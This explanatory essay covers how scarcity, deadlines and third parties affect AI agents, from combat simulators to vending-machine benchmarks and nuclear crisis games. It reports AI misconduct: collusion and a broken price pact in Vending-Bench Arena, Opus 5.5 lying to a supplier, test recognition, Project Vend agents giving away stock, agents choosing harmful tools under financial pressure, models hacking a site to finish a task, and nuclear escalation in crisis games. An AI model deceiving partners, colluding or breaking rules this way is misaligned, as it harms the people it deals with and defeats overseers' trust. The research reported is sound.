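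A penalty for each missile used would correct the habit of firing early during training. Firing early saves 8.75 turns but uses 6.25 more missiles than closing in, so it is better only while the penalty is below 8.75 / 6.25 = 1.4 turns per missile. Suppose the limit is four missiles, the penalty starts at zero, and each update raises it by 0.1 for every missile over the limit. The agent uses ten missiles at first, so the penalty rises to 0.6, then 1.2, then 1.8. Closing in becomes the better choice after the third update, when the penalty exceeds 1.4.

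An agent that always trained with the same number of missiles can still misjudge the value of each one when that number changes. For an agent that closes in, a third missile adds 0.8 to the average number of targets destroyed, but a fifth adds only 0.14. An agent that always starts training with the same number has no chance to learn how much more careful it should be when it starts with fewer.

A shortage of time has the opposite effect. If the agent has unlimited missiles but only ten turns, firing early destroys 2.44 targets on average, while closing in destroys at most one because the agent can't reach a second target in time. A general rule to slow down when something is scarce would therefore help when missiles are short but hurt when time is short. Deadlines also affect how language models behave in simulated crises.

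### Budgets that the agent can see

The constraint E[C] ≤ B limits only average use, so a single run can still need more than the budget. Closing in uses 3.75 missiles on average, within a budget of four, yet in 18% of runs four missiles don't destroy all three targets. An aircraft that runs out can't use missiles left over from another flight. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents that work through a request in many steps. Standard methods hold the expected cost to one fixed limit. Some newer methods take the remaining allowance into account, so one policy can serve many budgets, but they also constrain the average and don't guarantee that each request stays within its limit.

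To ration its supply within a run, the policy needs the amount left as an input. Suppose one target remains. With four missiles, the agent can fire three from long range and, if they all miss, close in for the last shot. This plan succeeds 93% of the time and takes 4.2 turns on average, compared with 99.8% and 6.2 turns if the agent closes in at once. With one missile, firing from long range succeeds only 30% of the time, while closing in succeeds 80% of the time. If the inputs don't include the missile count, they are identical in these two situations, and the policy has to respond in the same way.

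A network with memory could count its shots, but the count helps only if the network also has the starting number of missiles. An ammunition counter that programmers add after training, or one that always read "full" during training, would be as little use as a spare input slot left empty throughout training.

Programmers can also enforce a budget from outside the agent. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does this for mobile-phone base stations, each with its own energy budget. During training, the stations can exceed their budgets, but this raises the penalty for using energy. In actual use, a filter shuts down any station that lacks the energy for another step. The filter keeps every station within its budget but doesn't make it save energy for when it is most useful, so a station that wastes its supply in the morning will be off in the evening.

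Once a shortage begins, an agent could try to learn how much value to place on each unit of the scarce resource. *Learning-Assisted Algorithm Unrolling for Online Optimization with Budget Constraints* (2022) observes that budgeting would be very easy if the agent knew the best value at the start, but that finding it by repeated adjustment takes many steps. A pilot with four missiles has few chances to make those adjustments.

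### Winning one battle and losing the next

Scarcity becomes more serious when there is a third party, because the survivors of one fight are the supplies for the next. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of battle losses during the First World War. If all units can fire at any enemy and both sides are equally effective, each side's losses are proportional to the size of the other:

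dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = −kx

Here x and y are the sizes of the two forces, and k is how quickly one unit destroys enemies, so x² − y² stays the same throughout the battle. If 100 units fight 80 until one side is gone, the larger force wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 units left.

If a fresh force of 70 then arrives, it beats the 60 survivors and has √(70² − 60²), or about 36, left, even though it was the smallest of the three.

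| What the force of 100 does | Result |
|---|---|
| Fights the 80, with nobody else present | Wins and keeps 60 |
| Fights the 80, then the 70 | Loses; the 70 keep about 36 |
| Fights the 70, then the 80 | Loses; the 80 keep about 36 |
| Waits while the other two fight, then attacks the winner | Wins and keeps about 92 |

The largest force can't win by changing the order of its battles, so, like the weakest player in the three-way duel, it needs the other two to weaken each other. But if it waits for that, they might form a coalition instead.

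An agent that trained only on duels wouldn't learn to preserve its units if its reward was 1 for any win, as it was in one-on-one Generals.io. A win with 60 survivors earns the same reward as a win with five, and the survivors have no further use because the duel is over. This is a problem whenever the survivors matter for a later fight. It doesn't depend on Lanchester's formula, whose assumptions real battles rarely fit because forces retreat, hide and get reinforcements.

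### Apples that grow back slowly

Scarcity can also change how agents treat each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Gathering game, in which two agents collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no direct reward, but it leaves more apples for the shooter.

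The researchers trained agents with different delays before apples grew back. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples came back quickly, but learned to fire at each other often when apples were scarce. Firing takes time that an agent could spend collecting, so it is worthwhile only if there aren't enough apples for both.

The researchers observed each of these agents at the level of scarcity it had trained under, so we can't tell from the results how an agent that was peaceful when apples were plentiful would behave if apples suddenly ran short. It might stay peaceful, at least until it had trained further.

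Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied a larger group in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation*. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and a patch picked bare never grew back. As the agents became better at collecting, they destroyed the patches and everyone's reward fell. Later in training, they became better at using their beams to force each other out of the game temporarily. With fewer agents collecting at any moment, the apples lasted longer. The supply recovered because agents kept each other away from the apples, as they had no way to talk or agree on a limit.

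### Language models that share a fishery

GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), tests language models on a similar problem but lets them talk to each other. In the fishing version, five agents running on the same model privately decide each month how much to catch, then discuss the result. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The other two versions use a pasture and a pollution limit.

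The fishery is easy to ruin. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the same catch the next month, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tonnes, but only 40 are left.

A run of the fishery simulation can last 12 months, but it ends early if the fish stock falls below 5 tonnes. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. None of the models had trained in the fishery. They are also two years old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models would do.

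Some failures happened because agents didn't work out how much they could take from the shared supply. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a variant of the prompt that tells each agent how much everyone can take before next month's supply shrinks. This information substantially improved survival in the original experiments, which suggests that many agents had been overfishing without foreseeing the consequences.

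Other failures occurred when Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose goal was to maximise its own catch at the group's expense. Inequality rose and in some cases cooperation collapsed, so knowing the sustainable catch isn't enough when another actor aims to exceed it.

Researchers still use the game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs it with groups of three and five, and varies the relationships between agents and who is connected to whom. But each group stays the same size throughout a run, and the four models date from 2024 and 2025.

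### A vending machine and $500

Tests in which an agent runs a business combine a limited budget with many other actors. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often got worse over time. Most failures came from agents losing track of the business, even before anyone tried to cheat them. They forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some never recovered. The failures had no clear link to when a model's memory filled up.

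The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised, or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the run ends if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Only the final bank balance counts, so the agent should stop restocking near the end, when it could no longer sell the goods.

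Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by mid-November 2026 with an average of $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had $15,515, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 12th with $9,628. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs, the AI testing company that runs the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. The best model made about a quarter of that estimate, which is not based on a person playing.

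Cash is scarcest at the start. An agent with $10,000 in the bank can buy whatever fits in the machine, so poor prices and poor planning are more likely to limit its profit than lack of money. Fable 5.2 budgeted badly, placing only small orders and missing wholesale discounts. It also bargained weakly with suppliers and paid 40% more for the same goods.

Fable 5.2 also recognised the test and remembered details from the original paper. It treated customers' complaints as exam questions and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its low score. Still, an agent that has read about the simulation is no longer just budgeting under uncertainty, so its score is harder to apply to a real shop.

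### The same models with rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average results for the three models alone (six runs) and together (four Arena games).

| Model | Alone | With two rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
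| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three made less money with rivals nearby. That doesn't mean they made worse decisions, because they also had to compete for customers. Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share, but four games are too few to conclude that it handles competition better.

In an earlier game, two models made a mistake that clearly involved another actor. Three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. The rivals could afford their stock and had set a profitable price, but they relied on a promise that Sol had an incentive to break.

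Willingness to collude varies between versions of a model. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

Even the solo test includes many other actors, and the models sometimes mistreated them. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. A high balance can therefore come from careful purchasing or from lying to suppliers.

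A final balance also doesn't show how much of an agent's result came from budgeting and how much from negotiation. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, says more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded, and notes that other tests now attribute gains and losses to particular actions. A more direct check would be to run the same model with $500 and with $5,000 using the same suppliers, then switch to honest suppliers without changing the amount of money.

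### Project Vend's customers

Anthropic had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a real shop in its San Francisco office with equipment from Andon Labs. In the first phase, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling products, notably tungsten cubes, well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business, although Claudius was good at finding suppliers.

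Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The upgrade changed several things at once, but seeing purchase prices filled an obvious gap, since a shopkeeper who doesn't know what an item cost can't tell whether a discount leaves any profit.

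Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. However, the new agent tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Limiting discounts and giveaways had little effect on the agents' willingness to please customers, and the money went to refunds and credits instead.

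The remaining failures mostly involved people. One employee nearly got the agents to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958. Another convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, they talked Claudius into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

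Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful to people caused many of these problems. If so, a larger budget would only have let the shop give away more.

### Real businesses and financial pressure

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start their own businesses and sell to the public. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from December 2026. Three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business, and all 15 lost money.

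| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

No business ran out of cash, since the largest loss was $503. Astra came first by spending little, and it turned away customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable 5.2 sold the most but spent more on advertising than its sales could cover. A business that did nothing would have beaten all 15. The 77-hour limit favours caution because it leaves an agent little time to recover what it invests, and the same spending might look better after a year.

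Losing money can also change what an agent is willing to do. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt after ordinary coordination failures in a supply chain. Financial trouble could change which tools the agents used to recover their losses and how often they used them, and the options were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. The researchers had supplied those options, so the results don't show how often a real business agent would find and use them. But other agents caused the shortage of money in this simulation, and a test with a single well-funded agent would have missed its effects.

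## Combat simulators: from duels to operations with many sides

A fighter pilot can run low on missiles and meet a third party in the same flight. The agent that won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020 had trained against one opponent at a time, with a gun that never ran out of ammunition. Since then, US military programs have put such agents in real aircraft and begun to add more planes. Other agents have started to play simulated naval and air operations against people. Almost all of this work still has only two sides.

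### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether an agent could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams entered, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built for the contest. Every fight was between two F-16s. Tim Grayson, a DARPA office director, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. He thought machines were still a long way from managing a whole battle.

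*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that received the exact position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft, along with details of their own plane such as fuel and thrust. There was no sensor noise, so an agent never had to search for its opponent or estimate the opponent's position. It could move the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times a second.

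An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The agents did not have to pull a trigger or conserve ammunition. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

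Heron Systems, a small US company, built the winning agent, Falco. It trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the plane. Falco faced much more varied opponents than an agent that only plays copies of itself, and Heron's lead developer credited the league with making it robust. But Falco fought these opponents one at a time, so the league gave it no practice against two or more aircraft at once.

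In the final, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, who flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. Falco mostly won by shooting as the two planes first met, often from nearly head-on. The contest rules didn't let agents learn during the event, but Banger could, and in the fifth fight took the fighting down towards the altitude limit. Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit in almost half of defensive situations, but Heron had since fixed the problem. Banger lasted longer in that fight but still lost.

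The head-on attacks depended partly on the simulator's rules. In training flights, US pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. Both simulated aircraft routinely broke these limits. Real combat has no such limits, so Falco's tactic isn't impossible, but Banger had spent years learning to avoid it. The simulator also gave agents less reason to be careful, since Pope and colleagues don't list a collision among the ways to lose.

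Falco's aim also depended on perfect information. The cone was 2 degrees wide, so at 1,000 feet it reached about 17 feet to either side of its centre line. A 20-foot error in the opponent's reported position could turn a hit into a miss.

Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. The problem shows how much the result of a single fight could depend on details of the simulation, though it is little evidence of how well the agents flew.

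### From the simulator to real aircraft

The trials helped prepare for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which put agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. A later program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), focuses on fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles.

| Test | What was new | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
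| X-62A, December 2022 | A real aircraft | Simulated opponents |
| X-62A, September 2023 | A human opponent in the air | One F-16 |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Data from a real infrared sensor | Airborne targets |
| AIR, July 2026 | An F-16 that keeps its standard core software | None in the first flight's description |
| AIR, planned | Longer ranges, wingmen, electronic warfare | Up to four aircraft |

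The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flight tests in December 2022, some of them dogfights and others one-on-one fights beyond visual range. DARPA (2023) reported that the ACE team had no major problems but found some differences from its simulations. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first dogfights in the air between an AI-controlled F-16 and one with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the planes came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was four times the 500-foot minimum distance that the AlphaDogfight aircraft repeatedly violated.

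The X-62A is a real aircraft, but James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, told Aerospace America that its agents had "perfect" information and dealt with simulations, not live sensors. In the April 2026 tests, however, agents used an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.

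Work on larger groups began in simulation. DARPA (2020) hired five companies to extend the one-on-one agents to two-on-one and two-on-two fights. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* describes simulated fights with several aircraft, within and beyond visual range. DefenseScoop (2022) then reported AIR's call for agents that could fight this way in live flights.

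AIR flew its first agent in July 2026. According to DARPA (2026), a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. Agents in these aircraft have to use the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet, so they have the same gaps in what they know. They will start with dogfights, move to one-on-one fights at growing distances, and then fly two against two and four against four. With a wingman, the agent also has to communicate, keep clear of the other plane, divide up targets and manage weapons while obeying the training rules. Valpiani said a new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four against four.

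According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights by September 2026, and beyond-visual-range combat was the next step. Only two months later, in November, software called Hivemind flew several uncrewed combat aircraft in formation and carried out longer-range tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

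Each of these steps added something that AlphaDogfight lacked, but the planned fights are still between two teams. The public descriptions of ACE and AIR mention no neutral aircraft, civilians or third state, and no public trial in either program has brought in an unannounced third side, though classified tests may have. DARPA has considered such changes, because its SAIL-ON program covered a civilian town near the target and an enemy jet that arrives halfway through.

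Neutral aircraft matter more once agents lose perfect information and have to use real sensors to work out whose aircraft they have found. Suppose a radar shows one hostile aircraft and nine airliners, and the identification system labels 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of airliners as hostile. On average, it gives that label to 0.95 hostile aircraft and 0.45 airliners, so about a third of the aircraft labelled hostile are airliners. If every aircraft outside the agent's team was an enemy in training, the agent had no reason to learn to wait for a second check.

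### Agents in larger air battles

Published simulations include much bigger fights than the flight tests did. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), each aircraft has one policy for fighting and another for escaping, and a commander policy chooses between them. The commander helped small teams, and in one fight of two against four, the smaller team destroyed two opponents. But as the number of aircraft grew, results moved closer to draws and equal numbers of wins and losses, about what the researchers would expect from evenly equipped teams with no commander.

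The paper attributes the results mainly to the inputs, which cover only three opponents around each agent. An agent facing four opponents has no input for one of them, and an agent facing ten has none for seven. A duelling agent has the same problem when a newcomer arrives, because its input slots are also fixed. The mix of aircraft types also affected the results, because one type was better at combat than the other.

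Such a system can sometimes handle larger battles. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) reports an 80% win rate in fights of ten against ten, though these still involve only two sides. Its agents trained at gradually increasing difficulty with information about the whole battle, but each flies independently after training. Their commander chooses between attacking, getting behind an enemy and fleeing. The opponents used the same three behaviours in fixed proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%. The result therefore shows that choosing a behaviour to suit the situation beats a fixed mixture, which is easier than beating a team that also plans.

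An agent trained with more realistic weapons doesn't necessarily learn to ration them. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), two F-16s fight two others beyond visual range, and each plane has radar and six missiles. In one version, a learned policy flies only the leader on one side. In the other, it flies both planes on that side and can observe the whole scene. The opponents follow expert-written rules.

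The fight ends as soon as any aircraft is lost, so the learner gets no practice at the two-against-one fight that would follow. It also has no later fight to save missiles for. Scripted rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. Scripting these tasks is sensible engineering because the rules don't depend on what the agent has learned, but success in the simulator then doesn't show whether the policy could handle them itself.

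*BVR Sim* (2026) tested a change of aircraft. An agent trained only on the F-16, in one-on-one fights against an opponent that followed fixed rules, flew four other types of aircraft without retraining. A separate controller turned its tactical commands into movements of each plane's controls. The agent won 45.5% of its fights on average with the right controller settings for each plane, but only 13.2% with the F-16's settings.

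Some tactics carried over to a new plane when engineers made the necessary adjustments for the agent. They could do this because they knew which planes would be used and how each one flies. They cannot make a similar adjustment for a neutral aircraft or a third air force, because the agent's tactics would have to change.

### The Mindgame tournament and zero-sum planning

Agents are also playing in simulations of whole operations. In the US Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors play online against an AI-controlled adversary. The game includes drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no final results yet. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that the agent has no fixed script and adjusts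 its strategy during the game. A language model will help the human players review their decisions afterwards.

The games use Command: Professional Edition, a commercial simulator. Its maker, Matrix Pro Sims, says in *Command* that it mainly covers single engagements and military operations but can also handle wider strategy. The agent comes from Strategy Robot, founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who helped create the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. Monch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reports that the company set out to apply Libratus's technology to military simulations and won a $10 million contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology.

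A US small-business research topic, published by G2Xchange, sets out requirements for a similar system. It should find approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information. It should use self-play to develop plans for both Blue, the friendly side, and Red, the enemy, without prior assumptions about the enemy's tactics. It should handle thousands of ships, aircraft and other assets on modest computers and produce plans that commanders can understand. Above all, it should beat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in exercises.

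Assuming two sides with opposite interests gives a planner a clear standard to measure plans against. For any Blue plan x, a program can look for Red's most damaging reply y and compare the result with v, the value of the game:

gap(x) = v − min_y u(x, y)

Suppose Blue attacks in the north or the south while Red defends one of the two. Blue's points are:

| | Red defends north | Red defends south |
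|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks north | 0 | 2 |
| Blue attacks south | 1 | 0 |

Blue's best plan is to attack north a third of the time, at random, which earns 2/3 of a point on average wherever Red defends. If Blue attacks north half the time, Red can hold it to 1/2 by always defending north, so this plan falls short of the best one by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Blue can calculate this gap without knowing Red's habits. A commander who had to stop searching for a better plan early would then know how much the current one could still improve.

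In a simulator with thousands of assets, nobody can check every reply. Researchers can train an opponent to attack the plan, as they did with KataGo, but if it finds no weakness, the opponent may just not have been good enough. Mindgame is a useful test because, over four months, many people will look for tricks that Strategy Robot's agent didn't meet in its preparation.

### What a neutral country does to the plan

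Now suppose a neutral country near the northern route enters the war if Blue attacks there, and Blue loses 3 points when it does. The plan that earned 2/3 of a point now loses 1/3 of a point on average wherever Red defends, because a third of the attacks bring in the neighbour. If Blue always attacks south, the neighbour stays out and Blue scores at least zero.

Counting the neighbour as part of Red doesn't change Blue's best plan. In a worst-case calculation, the neighbour then joins the war wherever Blue attacks, which takes 3 points from every cell in the table, so Blue still provokes the neighbour a third of the time.

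Designers could instead write the neighbour's reaction into the simulator as a fixed rule. The game would still have two players, and the program would correctly find that Blue should always attack south. This is practical when the designers know how the neighbour will react. If the neighbour can bargain with both sides or change its mind during the war, it is a third player, and the two-player guarantee no longer applies. Pluribus did well at poker without that guarantee, but countries at war, unlike poker players, often form alliances.

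A zero-sum score also cannot represent outcomes that both sides want to avoid, such as a wider war or civilian deaths, and gives an agent no reason to look for a ceasefire.

In wargames between people, organisers often have a green team play allies, neutral countries or local people, while a white team referees. Simulators can include the same parties but give them much less freedom, for example as a town to avoid or an airliner that keeps to its route when shooting starts. An agent trained with either might learn not to hit civilians, but unless its training also includes a government that can respond, it won't learn that a stray missile could lead a country to close its airspace.

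The scoring rules matter as much as the choice of actors in the simulation. If beating the red team counts most, a plan that wins quickly but draws a neighbouring country into the war could still score highest, unless the evaluators deduct points for widening the conflict.

### Hopes and doubts among wargamers

*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who runs the US Air Force Department's studies and analysis division, expects AI to help on both sides of a wargame. Niewood said in November 2026 that tools for exploring Blue's plans work equally well for Red. Niewood also hopes AI can imitate individual commanders and introduce some of the confusion of war, which current games handle poorly. Niewood warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans.

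That warning fits better with studying how particular opponents behave than with looking for an equilibrium. An equilibrium plan doesn't predict what a particular Red will do. Blue needs a prediction when a neutral country's choice affects the result, because Blue has to know what would bring that country into the war.

The Air Force's plans could eventually include neutral countries. In November 2025, the Air Force asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" and can play against people or alongside them. Taken literally, this would cover neutral governments, civilian aircraft, and the two armed forces. It would still matter whether those agents had their own goals or only followed a script.

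Others want people to keep control of the strategy. In NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023), a practitioner named Mainz said that people would still supply the initial strategy and that the military wouldn't trust "black box AI" with lives. The small-business topic similarly requires plans built from parts that commanders recognise.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as an expert does. In these games, players argue for what their moves would achieve, and a facilitator or the group judges the arguments. Professionals mostly use wargames to study how people reach decisions, and the final result may matter less than what happens along the way. A model has no grudge against another player, remembers far more than any official and may fail to keep a secret. Cohen also cites OpenAI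 models that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as evidence that a model may break rules to complete a task.

"Ever" is a strong claim, given how quickly the models have improved, and better instructions might produce convincing grudges or lapses of memory. Cohen's argument is about language models, so it doesn't show that Strategy Robot's agent will play badly. But it does point to a limit on what a win by that agent would mean. Beating people at a two-sided game shows that a plan is hard to counter, but not how a tired or angry ally would react to it, which a government may need to know. Personal motives matter more with three or more players, because they can determine whom a kingmaker helps.

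AI can also help with a wargame without playing in it. Global 21, the largest game in the US Naval War College's history, had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes how simulations helped decide the outcomes of combat, while the organisers tested AI tools for analysing the game during play. It would be hard to repeat an event of that size with one more country involved. Agents could play thousands of such games, but the results would be informative only if their training had included other countries too.

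## Language models in two-state crisis games and two-party conversations

Language models have also played military crisis games, usually between two states. Unlike the combat agents, they didn't train in these games, so having only two states and a fixed list of moves didn't affect what they learned, but it does limit what researchers can learn by testing them.

One setting in which language models are trained, the conversation between a user and an assistant, resembles a two-player game. The limits of this setting matter when a third party's words enter the conversation.

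### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed crisis games are in *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

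One state, Alpha, has 1,944 nuclear warheads. The other, Beta, has 347 but a much larger army. On every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and privately chooses its actual one, which may be different. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can react until the next turn.

The models pick from 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Another 11 are non-nuclear measures, from formal protests to all-out conventional war, and 10 are nuclear measures, from a warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Nuclear-level moves carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that makes the move more extreme, and only the side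 that has the accident knows about it.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The one exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which never went beyond a nuclear warning. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to the start line, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

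All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing slightly less extreme nuclear options. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time.

The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
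|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

(The wins and losses leave out games between copies of the same model.)

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne suspects that training on human raters' preferences gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that holds until defeat looks certain. If that is right, a model that seems safe in one test could behave very differently in another with the same rules but less time.

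The reversal is unlikely to be pure luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. In one, the leader is told that defeat means the end of the government and prison or execution for its leaders, and that "all options must be considered". In another, the side that strikes first will probably survive. The scenarios without deadlines contain nothing so extreme. Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the rest of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

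### What the rules reward

Concessions had little chance of helping anyone in this game. The side with the more aggressive move gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the two moves' hidden numbers. Leaving out some adjustments, the rule is

change in territory = k(a − b)

Here a is the player's own move, b is the opponent's and k is a constant. If the opponent launches a full-scale conventional assault (value 80), the gap is −80 for returning to the start line (value 0) and −85 for a symbolic concession (value −5). The concession loses more ground than returning to the start line whatever the opponent does. It gains nothing in return, because territory is zero-sum and the game has no settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting on.

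Another rule makes the first use of nuclear weapons more attractive. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities has a value of 850, but the simulator counts it as 350 until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Against an opponent at 80, the gap is 270 before that first use and 770 after it.

The models couldn't see these numbers, and winning or losing didn't change their networks. The rules could affect them only through the scenario text and the results of earlier turns, where they saw territory change hands. So the scoring doesn't fully explain why they never conceded. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to choose, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game didn't offer a compromise that left both sides better off, so it can't show whether the models would have refused one.

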